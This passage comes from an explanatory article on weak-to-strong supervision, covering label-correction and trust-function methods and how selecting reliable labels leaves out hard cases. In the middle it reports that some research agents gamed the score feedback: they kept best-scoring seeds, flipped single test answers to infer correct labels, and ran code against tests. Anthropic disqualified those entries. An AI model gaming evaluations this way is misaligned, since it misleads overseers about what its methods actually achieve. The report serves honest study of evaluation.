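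| Label correction | Its answers before any training | Labels, weighted by an estimate of how often the teacher errs on such examples | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Which examples lie close together in its activations | Labels that agree with those of nearby examples | 0.75 |

The first is like the earlier student that could already tell striped birds from plain ones, so even a teacher with large blind spots can give it most of what it needs.

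Like a trust function, the third chooses labels, but it examines the student's activations instead of the teacher's and needs no correct answers. It keeps labels that the student could easily predict from its own features. It should therefore remove scattered mistakes but keep consistent ones, such as the wrong name for every striped bird.

These methods did not always work elsewhere. Anthropic reports that the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, about twice what the researchers' own best method achieved on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code, because it depended on the student's untrained answers, which were much poorer there. Label correction gave no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also traced this failure to the untrained model, whose preferences between responses were too weak to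 correct many labels. They had asked it only for a one-letter choice, so a better way of questioning it might have worked.

The agents had no correct labels to train on, but such labels still guided their search, because each time an agent submitted predictions it received a PGR computed using the correct labels. Agents could submit as often as they liked, and some exploited this. One trained many copies of a model from different random starts, kept the copy with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Others changed their answer to a single test question and worked out the correct answer from whether the score went up. On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.

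Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But even without cheating, a search over hundreds of hours selects methods that suit the test data, so the results on maths and code are better estimates than the 0.97 of what the methods can do. They are still somewhat too high, because the researchers allowed the methods' settings to be retuned for each new task.

### The cases that selection leaves out

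One objection to choosing labels by their reliability is that the least reliable ones belong to the hardest cases, where supervision matters most. The figures in *Trust Functions* support this. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, the trust function kept 239 of the 335 easiest maths problems but only 14 of the 890 in the hardest group listed, and the teacher had answered just three of those 14 correctly.

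The other methods have the same gap, although it is less visible. Yuan and colleagues' filter drops every problem that the weak teacher can't solve. Jin and colleagues' filter drops those that the strong model can't solve even with criticism. Rahman and colleagues excluded problems that their models failed in all 16 attempts, because reinforcement learning needs at least one successful attempt to reinforce.

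Leaving out hard cases can still be the right decision. Labels that are mostly wrong would mainly teach the student its teacher's mistakes, and the Llama model did get worse after training on random weak labels. Easy examples can also improve performance on hard ones if both depend on the same skill. The Qwen students improved on AIME, a difficult contest, after training mainly on easier problems, but random weak labels gave nearly the same improvement, so this result is only limited evidence for selection. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiment, training on easy puzzles with correct answers did not help with hard ones.

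The objection is strongest when the hard cases depend on a feature that the easy ones don't require. Suppose again that a teacher labels birds by background and gets 95 of 100 photographs right, but this time its activations contain a faint trace of the bird's shape. A good trust function could use the trace to find and remove the five errors. But the remaining labels would fit the background as well as they fit the bird, which is the same weakness that Liu and colleagues' confident examples have.

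Selection has removed the wrong labels but added no correct ones in their place, and measuring the accuracy of the retained labels would show only the improvement. To find out what the student learned, a developer would have to get correct labels for a random sample of the rejected examples and test the student on them. The developer could then add those few labelled examples to the training set, where each correctly labelled bird on a misleading background would give the student evidence that none of the 95 trusted labels can provide.
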